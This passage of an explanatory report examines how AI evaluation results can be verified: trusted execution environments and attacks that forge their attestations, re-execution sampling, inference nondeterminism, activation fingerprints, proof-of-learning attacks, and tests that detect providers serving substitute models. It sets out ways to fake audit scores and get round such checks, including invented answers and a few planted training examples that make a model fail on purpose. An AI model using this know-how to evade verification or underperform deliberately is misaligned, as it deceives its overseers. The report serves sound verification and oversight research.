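The overhead comes mainly from moving data, because each transfer between the main processor and the GPU requires encryption and extra copying. Asad and Grunseid found that calculation inside the GPU runs at full speed. A customer waiting for one reply will notice the delay, and *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a clear delay with models of up to 30 billion parameters. Audits are less affected because an auditor with 500 questions can submit them in large batches and spread the overhead across them.

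Large models pose a harder problem, because a leading developer's model may need many GPUs working together. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues wrote that the technology did not support more than one GPU. It now does, as the B200 measurements include encrypted traffic between GPUs. But this traffic adds further overhead, which grows with the share of time the GPUs spend exchanging data. Trask and colleagues still list large clusters as future work, and note that the most advanced models are growing beyond trillions of parameters.

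Some developers also use chips without these features. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, by elsiejang1, reports that Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, did not yet support confidential computing in October 2025. A developer using such chips would have to move its model to different hardware for the audit, and the auditor would need to check that the move had not changed the model's behaviour.

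### Trials with AI safety institutes

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the first trial between two organisations. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for working with private data, ran it in 2024 with staff from the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. The public model GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and five rows from a biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret questions. The process took 28 minutes with everyone on a call. Transferring the files, running the model and returning the results took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run.

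In March 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed a research agreement with OpenMined on confidential evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). But in January Brundage and colleagues had judged that the method needed significant efficiency improvements before it would be viable for the most advanced models.

A trial with real secrets followed in August. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced that outside evaluators had tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without either side seeing the other's material. One evaluator, the non-profit AVERI, used prompts from the industry benchmarking group MLCommons that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The other, Singapore's AI Safety Institute, used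 its own prompts about harmful content in the Singaporean context. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Google could see neither the prompts nor the model's responses.

Each side has to approve the other's code before anything runs, which is difficult if the code is a trade secret. Trask and colleagues therefore let each side black out the sensitive parts. The software then checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the TEE. This lets an evaluator be confident, without reading the hidden code, that it won't leak their questions.

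Some of Gemini's code was neither open to inspection nor limited to the approved list, because rewriting the model to use only open-source components would have taken too much engineering. Google told AVERI, which accepted the arrangement. Outsiders also could not reproduce the exact builds of Google's operating system for the TEE, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

These compromises matter because Google was both the cloud provider and the developer under evaluation in the pilot. Trask and colleagues base the security of a TEE on the assumption that the cloud provider and the chip maker will not collude against the user. The evaluators still had much better protection than Google's ordinary interface would have given them, but someone who suspected Google of cheating would not find the attestation very convincing.

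The pilot also did little to help outsiders check a result. It was designed to keep each side's information secret from the other, and Trask and colleagues publish no scores. AVERI's staff judged the model's answers, and an attestation cannot verify their judgement. To make this kind of evaluation a verifiable audit, the organisers would need to publish the result with an attestation that outsiders can check, and either mark the answers inside the TEE or have the graders sign their marks.

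### Trusting the chip and its software

A zero-knowledge proof is reliable as long as the mathematics and the verification software are sound, but a TEE also requires trust in its manufacturer. Sokolov observes that attestation shifts trust rather than removing the need for it, since the relying party now depends on the manufacturer's certificates, supply chain and handling of keys. In the Attestable Audits prototype, Amazon supplied the TEE technology and ran the cloud, so users would have to trust one company for both.

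The software around a TEE can fail even if the chip is sound. The security company Trail of Bits reviewed a TEE system that WhatsApp built to process private messages with AI. Its report, *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), lists 28 problems, eight of them severe enough that attackers might have bypassed the system's privacy protection. In one case, the system loaded some settings after the chip had taken the hashes. A malicious insider at Meta, WhatsApp's owner, could have used those settings to run harmful code, and the attestation would still have looked normal. An auditor's harness could have the same fault, since it also has many settings, such as the prompts and the number of attempts.

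Researchers have also repeatedly broken the hardware's guarantees. Schnabl and colleagues cite two recent examples, Heckler (2024) and BadRAM (2025). Heckler let an attacker who controlled the host's software, as a cloud provider does, get into protected virtual machines on Intel and AMD processors. Linux developers responded with fixes. BadRAM could make an AMD server give a valid attestation for software that had been tampered with. It generally required brief physical access to the server, and AMD released firmware updates.

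The TEE.fail attack, which researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix made public in October 2025, is more worrying for audits. With physical access to a server and inexpensive equipment, the researchers extracted secret keys from fully updated Intel and AMD systems. An attacker with these keys can forge attestations, and the researchers showed that this also undermines the protection of Nvidia's GPUs. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind.

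That reply may satisfy an ordinary cloud customer, who mostly worries about other customers and remote hackers. It is much less reassuring if the developer hosts its own audit, because the developer has unlimited physical access and a motive to cheat. Schnabl and colleagues argue that memory encryption protects their design against physical attackers, but TEE.fail shows that this protection is not guaranteed on the Intel and AMD chips they suggest as alternatives to Amazon's. The danger is even greater if the host is a state under audit.

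A forged attestation can't be told apart from a genuine one, and the forger may need the keys from only one chip. A relying party can reduce the risk by deciding in advance which chips it will accept attestations from, and by having somebody other than the developer guard those chips. This brings back some of the reliance on people that the TEE was supposed to remove, but guarding a few servers for a week is a much smaller task than supervising a whole company.

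### Running the same audit on several vendors' hardware

Schnabl and colleagues partly address doubts about any one manufacturer by suggesting that the parties run the audit separately on several vendors' TEEs. Each relying party can then choose which attestation to believe. One that trusts Intel but not Amazon can use Intel's, and a very cautious one can require that they all agree. The researchers acknowledge that this puts the weights and questions in several places, so one broken TEE is enough to leak them.

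Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of breaking each vendor's TEE, independently of the others. With three vendors, the chance that the attacker can forge all three attestations is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. But the chance that at least one TEE leaks its secrets is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, compared with 5% for a single vendor.

The gain is smaller in practice because the chances are not independent. TEE.fail affected both Intel and AMD. Two systems with processors from different companies may also rely on the same Nvidia GPUs, and a developer with physical access to one server in its data centre probably has access to the others. The loss of secrecy is hard to avoid. An auditor could limit how much of its test could leak by sending only a sample of the questions to the second and third vendors' TEEs. The developer can't do the same with its model, because every TEE needs a complete copy.

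The three scores may also differ slightly when nothing has gone wrong, because chips from different vendors can round numbers differently, which may change some of the answers. The parties therefore need to decide beforehand how much disagreement they will accept. If one vendor's TEE gives 60 correct answers and another gives 61, there is little reason to worry, but if the second gives 150, something has gone wrong on at least one machine.

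Whether to run the audit on several vendors' hardware depends on what the parties most want to protect. The weights of an open model such as Llama are already public, so only the questions are at risk. The developer of a valuable secret model has more to lose. If somebody later finds a flaw in one of the chips, the parties can repeat the audit on better hardware, but that won't undo a leak of the weights.

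## Checking an audit by running parts of it again

A relying party that doesn't trust chip makers and can't get a cryptographic proof of the whole test can ask for re-execution, which means repeating all or part of a recorded computation to see whether the result matches. Repeating a whole audit takes about as much work as the original, but repeating a random sample is often enough to expose a false score.

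### How large a sample the checker needs

The developer first commits to a record of the audit. For Model A, the record has 500 entries, each with a question, the seed, the answer and the mark. If the model used a search tool, the entry also includes the search results, because a second search might find different pages. The developer builds a Merkle tree by hashing every entry, then repeatedly hashing the hashes in pairs until only one is left. Publishing this last hash commits the developer to the whole record. The developer can later reveal a single entry, with about nine of the intermediate hashes, to show that it belongs to the record.

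The checker, who may be the relying party or someone it trusts, then picks entries at random. The developer reveals them, and the checker runs Model A on the same questions and compares the answers.

If a fraction p of the entries is false, each random pick has a 1 − p chance of being genuine. The chance that k picks include at least one false entry is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose Model A's true score is 12% and the developer wants to report 6%. The developer must change 30 correct answers to wrong ones, so p is 30/500, or 0.06. If the checker repeats 50 answers, the chance of including at least one changed answer is 1 − 0.94^50, or 95.5%. This formula allows the same question to come up twice. If all 50 questions are different, the chance rises to about 96%.

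The sample size depends on the fraction of false answers and hardly at all on the length of the test. If 6% of the answers on a 50,000-question test were false, the checker would need to repeat only about 50 questions to have a 95% chance of finding a false one. Smaller fractions are harder to detect. On a 500-question test, five false answers are enough to move the score from 12% to 11%, and 50 repeats would find at least one of them only about 40% of the time. The checker would have to repeat 225 questions to reach 95%. If a regulation sets a limit very close to the reported score, a single false answer could decide whether the model passes, so the checker should repeat the whole test.

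A developer that wanted a high score would be easier to catch than one that wants a low score, which can hide its false answers among the 470 marked wrong. If a developer raised Model A's 60 correct answers to 90, all 30 false answers would be among those 90, and repeating ten of the 90 at random would find at least one false answer more than 98% of the time.

These figures assume that the developer cannot predict the sample. If it could, it would falsify only answers outside the sample. The checker must therefore choose the sample after the developer has committed to the record, using a source of randomness that neither side controls. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes the same principle applied to a model trained with the help of many untrusted computers. The computers' owners earn rewards for valid work and pay penalties for invalid work. Because they don't know which batches the project will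 check, they have a reason to do all of the work honestly.

The checker must also be allowed to run the model, which requires the weights. A developer that keeps its weights secret might let the checker work inside secure hardware or at a neutral computing site. Running the model on the developer's own machines would be less convincing, because the developer could set them up to replay the recorded answers.

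Finally, the figures assume that an honest repeat always matches the record exactly. With language models, it often doesn't.

### Why the same model can give different answers

A model can give different answers to the same input even when it always picks its most probable next token, a rule that should make the answers identical. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which the model Qwen-3-235B received the same input 1,000 times under this rule and produced 80 different outputs.

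The underlying cause is rounding. Computers store most of a model's numbers with a fixed number of significant digits, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. Adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which it rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,230 + 8 = 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a list of eight numbers that gave 102 different totals when added in different orders.

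Thinking Machines found that the main cause of the variation is not the one many engineers blame, which is that a GPU does thousands of calculations at once and they can finish in an unpredictable order. The same matrix multiplication gave identical results 1,000 times in a row on a GPU, and running a language model rarely involves operations whose result depends on which calculation finishes first.

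The main reason is that a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch varies. The software divides up its sums differently for small and large batches, to use the whole processor. The answer to one person's question can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. Different GPUs and software versions add further differences. In mixture-of-experts models, the other requests in a batch can also affect which parts of the model process a token.

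Most of these differences are tiny, but like the rounding in zero-knowledge proofs, they can change which token is most probable and so the rest of the answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that one reasoning model with 7 billion parameters varied by up to 9% in accuracy and up to 9,000 tokens in response length, depending on the type and number of GPUs and the batch size. Two honest auditors could therefore report noticeably different scores for the same model.

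### Making inference repeatable

One remedy is to make the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines identifies three operations in a typical language model that need this change: matrix multiplication, attention (which lets the model draw on earlier tokens) and a step that rescales the values between layers.

The change makes the model slower, because the software can no longer choose the fastest method for each batch. A summary on OpenAI's community forum, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, reports that the modified software produced the same output every time but took 42 seconds for a task that normally took 26. In *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), LMSYS measured an average slowdown of about 34% with two of the methods it tested, and expects further improvements. A slowdown of this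 size matters little for an audit, since Model A's 500 short answers would take perhaps a third longer.

Karvonen and colleagues point out that checking is simple under these conditions, since the checker runs the model once and looks for an exact match. But the checker then needs the same type of processor and software as the developer. A state that could not buy or did not trust the developer's chips would have to accept small differences in the results.

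### Telling rounding from cheating

Karvonen and colleagues designed Token-DiFR to tell small rounding differences from real changes to the model. It relies on a method that many systems use to choose tokens at random. The model gives each possible token a raw score, then the software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from the seed, which the checker also has.

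The checker feeds the recorded answer into the model and works out, at each position, which token the model would have picked next. It does not generate a new answer, because a single different token could make that answer drift away from the recorded one. A position scores zero if the model's pick matches the record; otherwise, its score is the gap between the two tokens' totals. A gap of 0.01 suggests a near-tie that rounding could have decided, while a gap of 3 would be hard to explain innocently. The checker averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with those from honest runs. Checking a finished answer this way is also faster than generating one, often by three to five times, because the model can process all the tokens at once.

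In tests on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, more than 98% of the tokens matched exactly between honest runs. The researchers then changed the set-up in ways that a provider might and measured how many tokens the method needed to detect each change, with false alarms limited to 1%. For the two smaller models, it detected large changes, such as storing the weights with only 4 bits each or using the wrong seed, within 100 to 500 tokens. Subtler changes, such as storing the model's working memory less precisely, typically took 1,000 to 5,000. Fifty of Model A's answers, at 50 tokens each, would give the checker 2,500 tokens, which should be enough to reveal a heavily compressed substitute but perhaps not a subtler change.

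The method was less reliable when the honest runs came from a mixture of GPUs. For the 30-billion-parameter model, the average gap did not reliably detect a small increase in randomness, or an error that made the software pick one of the top two tokens at random 1% of the time. The researchers recovered most of the lost accuracy by giving more weight to rare, large gaps. An auditor should do the same, because a developer could make a right answer wrong by changing a single word, and an average over thousands of tokens might hide that change.

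The seed also restricts what a cheat can do. A simpler check tests only whether the average probability of the recorded tokens is about what it should be. Karvonen and colleagues defeated this check by adjusting the randomness of a compressed model until its average token probability matched the original's, but Token-DiFR still detected the change.

The checker has to know exactly how the developer's software picks tokens. Karvonen and colleagues did not test speculative decoding, a common technique that speeds up a model by having a smaller one draft the text. The audit plan should also define which differences count as harmless. In the study, one widely used software package differed from the others about as much as one of the deliberate changes did, and the researchers left it out of their main comparison for the 30-billion-parameter model.

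### Fingerprints of the model's inner values

Another approach compares the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer. These contain much more information than the answer, but storing them all would take an enormous amount of space. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) keeps only the 128 largest values from the last layer, once every 32 tokens. Large values are less sensitive to rounding, so rerunning the same model on a different GPU gives nearly the same ones. The method compresses each set of 128 values to 258 bytes, so the record of Model A's whole test would take up roughly a quarter of a megabyte.

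Ong and colleagues report no false positives or false negatives in their tests of TOPLOC, which covered changes of model, prompt and numerical precision. Karvonen and colleagues, however, argue that TOPLOC uses one fixed threshold for every model and misses minor changes, such as some forms of compression. Their own version, Activation-DiFR, detected 4-bit compression from just two tokens on some models. The two teams tested different changes, so TOPLOC could make no errors in one paper's tests and still fail in the other's.

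Neither kind of fingerprint shows that the model wrote the answer. A developer could type a wrong answer to a chemistry question, feed it through Model A, and record the activations. The fingerprint would match because Model A produces those activations whenever it processes that text. This is a serious gap in an audit, since inventing answers is one of the simplest ways to fake a score. The checker can detect this by also rerunning the model with the same fixed seed and comparing the tokens.

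### How false alarms affect the sample

Any method that tolerates small differences will sometimes make mistakes, and the checker must allow for this when choosing a sample. Suppose a comparison catches every false answer but also wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If the checker repeats 50 answers from an honest developer, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will be flagged, so it would be unfair to fail the audit over a single flag.

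The checker could instead fail the audit only if at least three answers are flagged. An honest developer would then fail about 1.4% of the time, but the chance of catching the developer that changed 30 answers falls from 96% to about 68%. Repeating 100 answers and requiring at least four flags raises that chance to about 92%, and the honest developer would fail 1.8% of the time. If the parties can use identical hardware and repeatable software, it may be better to rerun each flagged answer with these and look for an exact match.

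### Settling a dispute between two full runs

A relying party with little computing power can have two other parties each run the whole audit, then examine only the points where they disagree. Suppose the developer reports that Model A got 60 questions right, while a government laboratory with a copy of the weights reports 150. In a refereed dispute, a third party finds the first step where the two computations differ and checks only that step.

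*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a version for neural networks. Each party commits to a list of every intermediate value, in which each entry includes a hash of all the earlier ones. The referee compares the two entries halfway through. If they match, the first difference is in the second half, and if they differ, it is at or before the halfway point. The referee keeps halving the remaining section until it reaches a single step whose inputs both parties agree on. It recalculates that step with the committed weights and rejects whoever got it wrong. A computation with a billion steps would take only about 30 comparisons. Some systems that process transactions for the Ethereum blockchain use the same idea, accepting results by default and investigating only when somebody objects.

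The referee always reaches the right answer if at least one party is honest. If both report the same false score, the referee has no dispute to examine. The method therefore suits parties with opposing interests, but they are the least likely to share a model's weights. A developer might give its weights to a laboratory in its own country, but a rival state could then suspect the two of colluding.

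Refereed disputes also need exact repeatability. Two honest parties with different GPUs would soon produce slightly different values, and the referee would blame one of them for a rounding difference. Xia and colleagues cite work that removes such differences between types of hardware.

### Proofs that check only a few random paths

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, from March 2026, also applies random sampling inside a single run of the model. The developer commits to all the activations as well as the weights. The checker picks one output value at random and asks for all the values from the previous layer and the weights used to compute it. The checker recalculates the output value, picks one of those earlier values at random, and repeats the process until it reaches the input.

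The checker follows a whole path because a check at one random place could miss a substitution that shows up only near the output. In the researchers' experiments, two similar models differed very little in their early layers.

This method is much faster than a full cryptographic proof. The researchers compared it with zkLLM on the same machine, using a model with 7 billion parameters, but took zkLLM's proof size from its original paper.

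| | Random path | zkLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the developer | About 6 milliseconds to commit to the values | 388 seconds |
| Time for the checker | 12 milliseconds | 2.4 seconds |
| Size of the proof | About 3.4 MB | 183 KB |

The guarantee is also much weaker. The researchers' formal argument covers only a developer that runs a different model and honestly commits to that model's activations, not one that makes up activations to fit a chosen answer. They tried several ways of making up activations on a 7-billion-parameter model, and none produced a matching path. The most successful attack, which swapped the most and least probable tokens, left errors roughly a tenth as large as those from the other attack on that model. The researchers acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist and that full security for language models is an open problem.

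If a layer has N values and the developer falsifies only one, a random path has at most a 1/N chance of passing through it. The 7-billion-parameter model has layers with 4,096 values, so by the detection formula, the checker would need more than 12,000 paths for a 95% chance of finding the false value. Checking that many paths would remove much of the method's advantage in speed and size.

The proof also reveals some of the weights and activations, and the checker must send its random choice after the developer commits. The developer therefore can't publish a single proof file for everyone, as it could with a zk-SNARK. The method seems best suited to catching a provider that routinely serves a cheaper model, since the checker gets many chances. It provides weaker evidence in a one-off audit in which the developer may have invented the answers.

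### Checking claims about training

A report on Model A may also make claims about its training, for example that the 500 questions were not in the training data. Repeating an entire large training run would be extremely expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to repeat small parts of it.

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia et al., 2021) proposed the best-known method. During training, the developer regularly saves copies of the unfinished weights, called checkpoints, and records which data it used between them. A checker loads one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next, and compares the result with the saved copy. Rounding errors build up during training, so the checker accepts a close match.

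Attackers can exploit this tolerance. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang et al., 2022) showed how to invent a series of checkpoints that ends at someone else's finished model, then slightly alter the data so that each checkpoint appears to lead to the next. This took less computation than honest training, whereas the original researchers had hoped that faking a record would always take at least as much. Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found further attacks and argued that proving security would require a better understanding of how training works.

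Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) applied similar checks to agreements that limit large training runs. Under his proposal, AI chips would occasionally store a fingerprint of the weights they were working on. Inspectors would collect these fingerprints from a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to explain each one with a training transcript, a record of the data, settings and checkpoints of a run. Inspectors could then rerun parts of the training described in the transcript. The detection formula applies here too, because a secret run that used more of the chips would be more likely to appear in the sample. But the inspectors would need to know where the chips were, and chips outside the system would go unchecked.

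In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) developed ways to check such transcripts, a problem they called proof-of-training-data. One of their tests relies on a model's brief memorization of the data it has just seen. At each checkpoint, the model should predict the most recent data in the transcript slightly better than similar data it has not yet reached. If the developer lists data it didn't train the model on, this effect will be missing. The tests caught the attacks on proof-of-learning known at the time.

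The researchers acknowledge that their tests can miss small additions to the data, such as the few examples needed to plant a hidden behaviour. This matters for Model A because the 500 test questions would be a tiny part of the training data, and so might a few hundred examples that taught the model to fail at chemistry. The checker also needs access to the weights and the training data.

Since then, software that produces repeatable results has let checkers demand a closer match, which leaves an attacker less tolerance to exploit. LMSYS developed its version partly to make reinforcement learning reproducible. Progress has been greatest for inference, though, and a large training run spread over thousands of chips is harder to repeat exactly.

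Cryptographic proofs of training, which ZkAudit demonstrated on small models, now work for some larger ones. Xia and colleagues review systems that prove fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) in which only a small set of added weights changes. One system, VeriLoRA, takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove a step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that speed, proving 1,000 steps would take 1.4 to 2.9 days. Another system, VFT, reportedly takes 17 to 31 seconds per step on several GPUs and can combine the proofs into one certificate for the whole run.

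Such a certificate would cover every example in the declared fine-tuning, including small additions that the tests of training transcripts can miss. It would not show how the developer trained the original model, so a checker still has to rely mostly on sampling and statistical tests for that.

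## Checking that the deployed model is the audited one

Even an accurate, fully checked audit is of little use to people who now use a different system. Continuity means that the audited result still holds for the system users have now. For Model A, it means that the model the public uses today would still score about 12% on the chemistry test under the audit's conditions.

### How continuity is lost

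Most differences between the audited system and the deployed one probably have innocent causes. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* points out that a product such as ChatGPT combines models with input and output filters, and that these parts keep changing after release. A developer may update the weights, compress them to save money, or tighten a filter after somebody finds a way around it. It may also rewrite the system prompt, the instructions that the software places before each user's message.

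Companies that host other developers' models make further changes. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) mentions compression, hidden watermarks that mark text as AI-generated, and mistakes in the settings. Hosts rarely document these choices, and some developers don't either. *API-TAIL* found that the developer of one model it tested ran its own service with a setting that makes the model less likely to reuse words.

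Model substitution is when a provider dishonestly serves a different model from the one that was audited. Replacing the model for a small share of requests is harder to notice than replacing it entirely, because most requests still go to the audited model. If a substitute costs a tenth as much to run and handles 10% of requests, the provider saves 9% of its running costs.

### A certificate for the audited pipeline

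*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* proposes a check with two stages. In the first, the developer loads its whole inference pipeline, including the model and the software that prepares inputs and processes outputs, into a group of TEEs. The auditor tests the pipeline there, and the TEEs then produce a certificate that identifies exactly what the auditor tested. The certificate goes into a public registry.

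In the second stage, whenever somebody uses the product, their software requests a certificate with each answer and looks for a match in the registry. Changing a single word of the system prompt would change the pipeline's hash, so the certificates would no longer match. The attested user sessions in Schnabl and colleagues' protocol work in much the same way.

The user's software could do this check automatically, as a web browser does with a website's certificate, and warn the user only if something is wrong. A match in the registry would confirm that an auditor had tested this pipeline, but not that it did well, just as a website's certificate confirms which site the user has reached but not that the site is honest. The software would therefore also need to know which results are acceptable. It should request certificates by default, because otherwise a provider could use the audited pipeline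 only for requests that ask for a certificate.

The paper acknowledges several difficulties:

- Developers may change their systems more often than auditors can test them.
- Both the audit and all later use must run inside TEEs. The paper expected the overhead to limit the method to a few critical systems.
- Users need a warning that they will notice without having to do any work.
- It is unclear how well the arrangement would stop an auditor from stealing the weights.

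The overhead is less of a problem than it was, since recent measurements on Nvidia's processors show a slowdown of a few percent for large jobs. Frequent updates are still a problem. The paper suggests that registries could track a model's versions, but it does not specify what they should record or how anyone would verify the entries.

### What the large providers offer

Users of the best-known services cannot yet get such a certificate. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assessed twenty ways of overseeing deployed AI models, using providers' documentation as of 22 May 2026. It covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and, in less detail, Amazon's Bedrock. It leaves out Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service because that service largely repackages OpenAI's.

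| Evidence a customer might want | What the four providers offered | Ansari's estimate of when it could be ready |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation that the model ran in a TEE | Google and Amazon rent out TEEs, but not as part of these model services. Anthropic and OpenAI documented nothing of the kind | 2–3 years |
| A certificate linking each answer to the input, the weights and the TEE | Nothing | 5–10 years |
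| A zero-knowledge proof of inference | Nothing | 5–10 years |
| Cryptographically signed test results | Unsigned reports only | 5–10 years |

Ansari blames the first gap on the providers' product choices, not on missing technology. Anthropic and Google do sign their models' intermediate reasoning. If a customer sends the reasoning back in a later request, Anthropic's software can use the signature to confirm that Claude wrote it. But the signature gives outsiders no evidence of which weights produced the final answer.

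The estimates are rough. A second person rated seven of the twenty methods, agreed with Ansari on five, and was slightly more pessimistic about the other two. The estimate of five to ten years for a certificate with each answer may be too cautious, since Schnabl and colleagues have already designed such a certificate. Ansari concludes that none of the twenty methods would be adequate against a highly capable state that ran the service itself.

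### Comparing a service with a reference

Without a certificate, outsiders can still learn something by sending a service questions and studying the answers. Asking the model for its name is not much use, because the provider can put any name in the system prompt. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, from researchers at Berkeley, points out that customers pay for a model's advertised size and performance but usually see only what they send and what comes back. It compares several ways to detect substitution, including cases where the provider serves a compressed model or switches models at random.

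In 2024, Gao and colleagues framed the problem as a statistical test of whether a service is running the same model as a reference copy. The checker sends the same prompts to both, collects several answers from each, and compares the answers token by token. If the models are the same, the service's answers should resemble the reference copy's answers as much as the reference copy's answers resemble each other.

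Suppose the checker cuts every answer off at 50 tokens. Two answers from the reference have the same token in 20 of the 50 positions on average, and so do two answers from the service. If an answer from one and an answer from the other also match in 20 positions, the distance between the models is:

20 + 20 − (2 × 20) = 0

If they match in only 17, the distance is 6. The checker then repeatedly compares the reference with itself to see how often chance alone produces a distance that large.

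In their simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia, and about ten answers per prompt. With false alarms limited to 5%, these 250 queries gave a median detection rate of 77.4% for compressed and watermarked models. The test also detected a small amount of extra training more than half the time, even when the training data was computer code and the test used Wikipedia. So if a developer retrained Model A on chemistry, an auditor might be able to detect the change from its answers on other subjects.

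The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones, which matters little if the two versions behave alike. The test also had more trouble telling closely related models apart. In a harder version that compared characters instead of tokens, it always detected swaps between different models, except for some within the Llama family, which it detected about three-quarters of the time.

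In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested four of Meta's Llama models across nine providers, covering 31 combinations of provider and model. Testing each combination cost less than $1. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had released, and some differed more than a different model would have. This doesn't show that any provider was cheating, since the test cannot distinguish a cheaper substitute from a badly chosen setting. But a customer relying on an audit of Meta's weights would have had reason to doubt that it applied to those eleven.

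A checker cannot get a reference copy of a secret model, but Gao and colleagues note that the reference can be the same service at an earlier date. The auditor of Model A could therefore save a few hundred answers during the audit, using the public settings and safeguards, and compare them with the live service's answers every month. The auditor would have to keep the prompts secret, because a developer that recognised them could send only those prompts to the audited model.

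### Allowing for honest differences

Repeating the same prompt ten times may reveal that a test is under way. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids this by sending each prompt to the service only once. The checker generates many answers to the same prompt on its own copy of the model, scores them along with the service's answer, and notes where the service's answer ranks. If the models are the same, the service's answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. Too many answers near the top or bottom suggest a different model. Zhu and colleagues tried the method on compression, harmful fine-tuning, jailbreak prompts and complete substitution, and report that it beat earlier tests when queries were limited.

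However, honest providers use many different settings, and a test that requires an exact match will wrongly flag some of them. *API-TAIL*, published in October 2026 by researchers at the company TokenRhythm, tries to distinguish the effects of these settings from model substitution. Its method relies on the fact that a change of settings usually shifts all the answers a little, while a substitute model produces a few answers that are very unlike the original's.

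The checker collects 200 answers, each to a different prompt. Using its own copy of the weights, it calculates how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it, compared with a typical answer from that model. It then adjusts for temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are, so that the 200 scores centre on zero. Finally, it counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising. The limit on this count comes from running the genuine model in 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

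The researchers tested services offering two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. Across 26 honest services with ordinary settings, the false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. The table shows how often the test detected a provider that replaced Qwen3.8-27B in 10% of requests.

| Substitute model | Short answers, 200 requests | Longer answers, 200 requests | Longer answers, 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
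| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (different family) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash (smaller sibling) | 83% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (sibling of a different design) | 73% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (previous release), from another host | 33% | 69% | 93% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (previous release), from its developer | 42% | 0% | 0% |

Answers from the previous release are hard to detect because most of them could have come from the new one. For short answers, the limit was seven surprising answers in 200. If a provider replaced 10% of the answers, about 20 would come from the old model, and about 40% of those would have to be surprising to trigger an alarm. This gap is worrying for continuity because a developer that served an old version by mistake would produce this kind of substitution.

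*API-TAIL* also reports that adapted versions of Gao and colleagues' and Zhu and colleagues' tests never detected a 10% substitution with 200 short answers, once the researchers had calibrated them to tolerate the same honest settings. This result counts less against the two tests than it seems to, because the TokenRhythm researchers adapted them themselves and built their own method to detect partial substitution. They also simulated the cheating by mixing real answers from the substitutes with answers they had generated themselves.

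Each audit costs less than $0.16 in fees and takes a few minutes of processor time, but the method requires the claimed model's weights. It also misses some compression. Services using 4-bit weights passed the test on short answers, and the test flagged those running Gemma only some of the time on longer answers. But it flagged one provider, which openly added its own system prompt, in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones.

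### Closed models and resellers

To check whether a reseller provides the same closed model as the developer, an outsider can use the developer's official service as a reference. *KBF* (2026) does this with questions of intermediate obscurity, because most models get common facts right and even a single model answers very obscure questions inconsistently. In a test with 16 commercial services, the method detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a reseller money and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. With so few of these comparisons, the actual false alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 17%.

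*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) also uses only the text of the answers. A small trial run is first used to predict how hard the audit will be. The full test is then meant to identify the substitute model and estimate the share of requests the provider diverts to it. This estimate is useful to a regulator, who might respond differently to 2% than to 60%.

Such tests have found problems among unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao and colleagues' test to three of them. At one, the answers sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed from the official ones on both mathematics and science questions. But the paper warns that passing the test does not certify a service as faithful, because the test covers only the samples collected. *API-TAIL* cites research showing that providers can also fake the fingerprints some of these methods rely on.

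Comparing a reseller's answers with the official service's can't show whether the official service still runs the audited model. If Model A's developer changed the model for everyone, the two sets of answers would still match. To detect the change, the checker would need the answers the auditor saved, or the developer's cooperation.

### Spot checks with the provider's help

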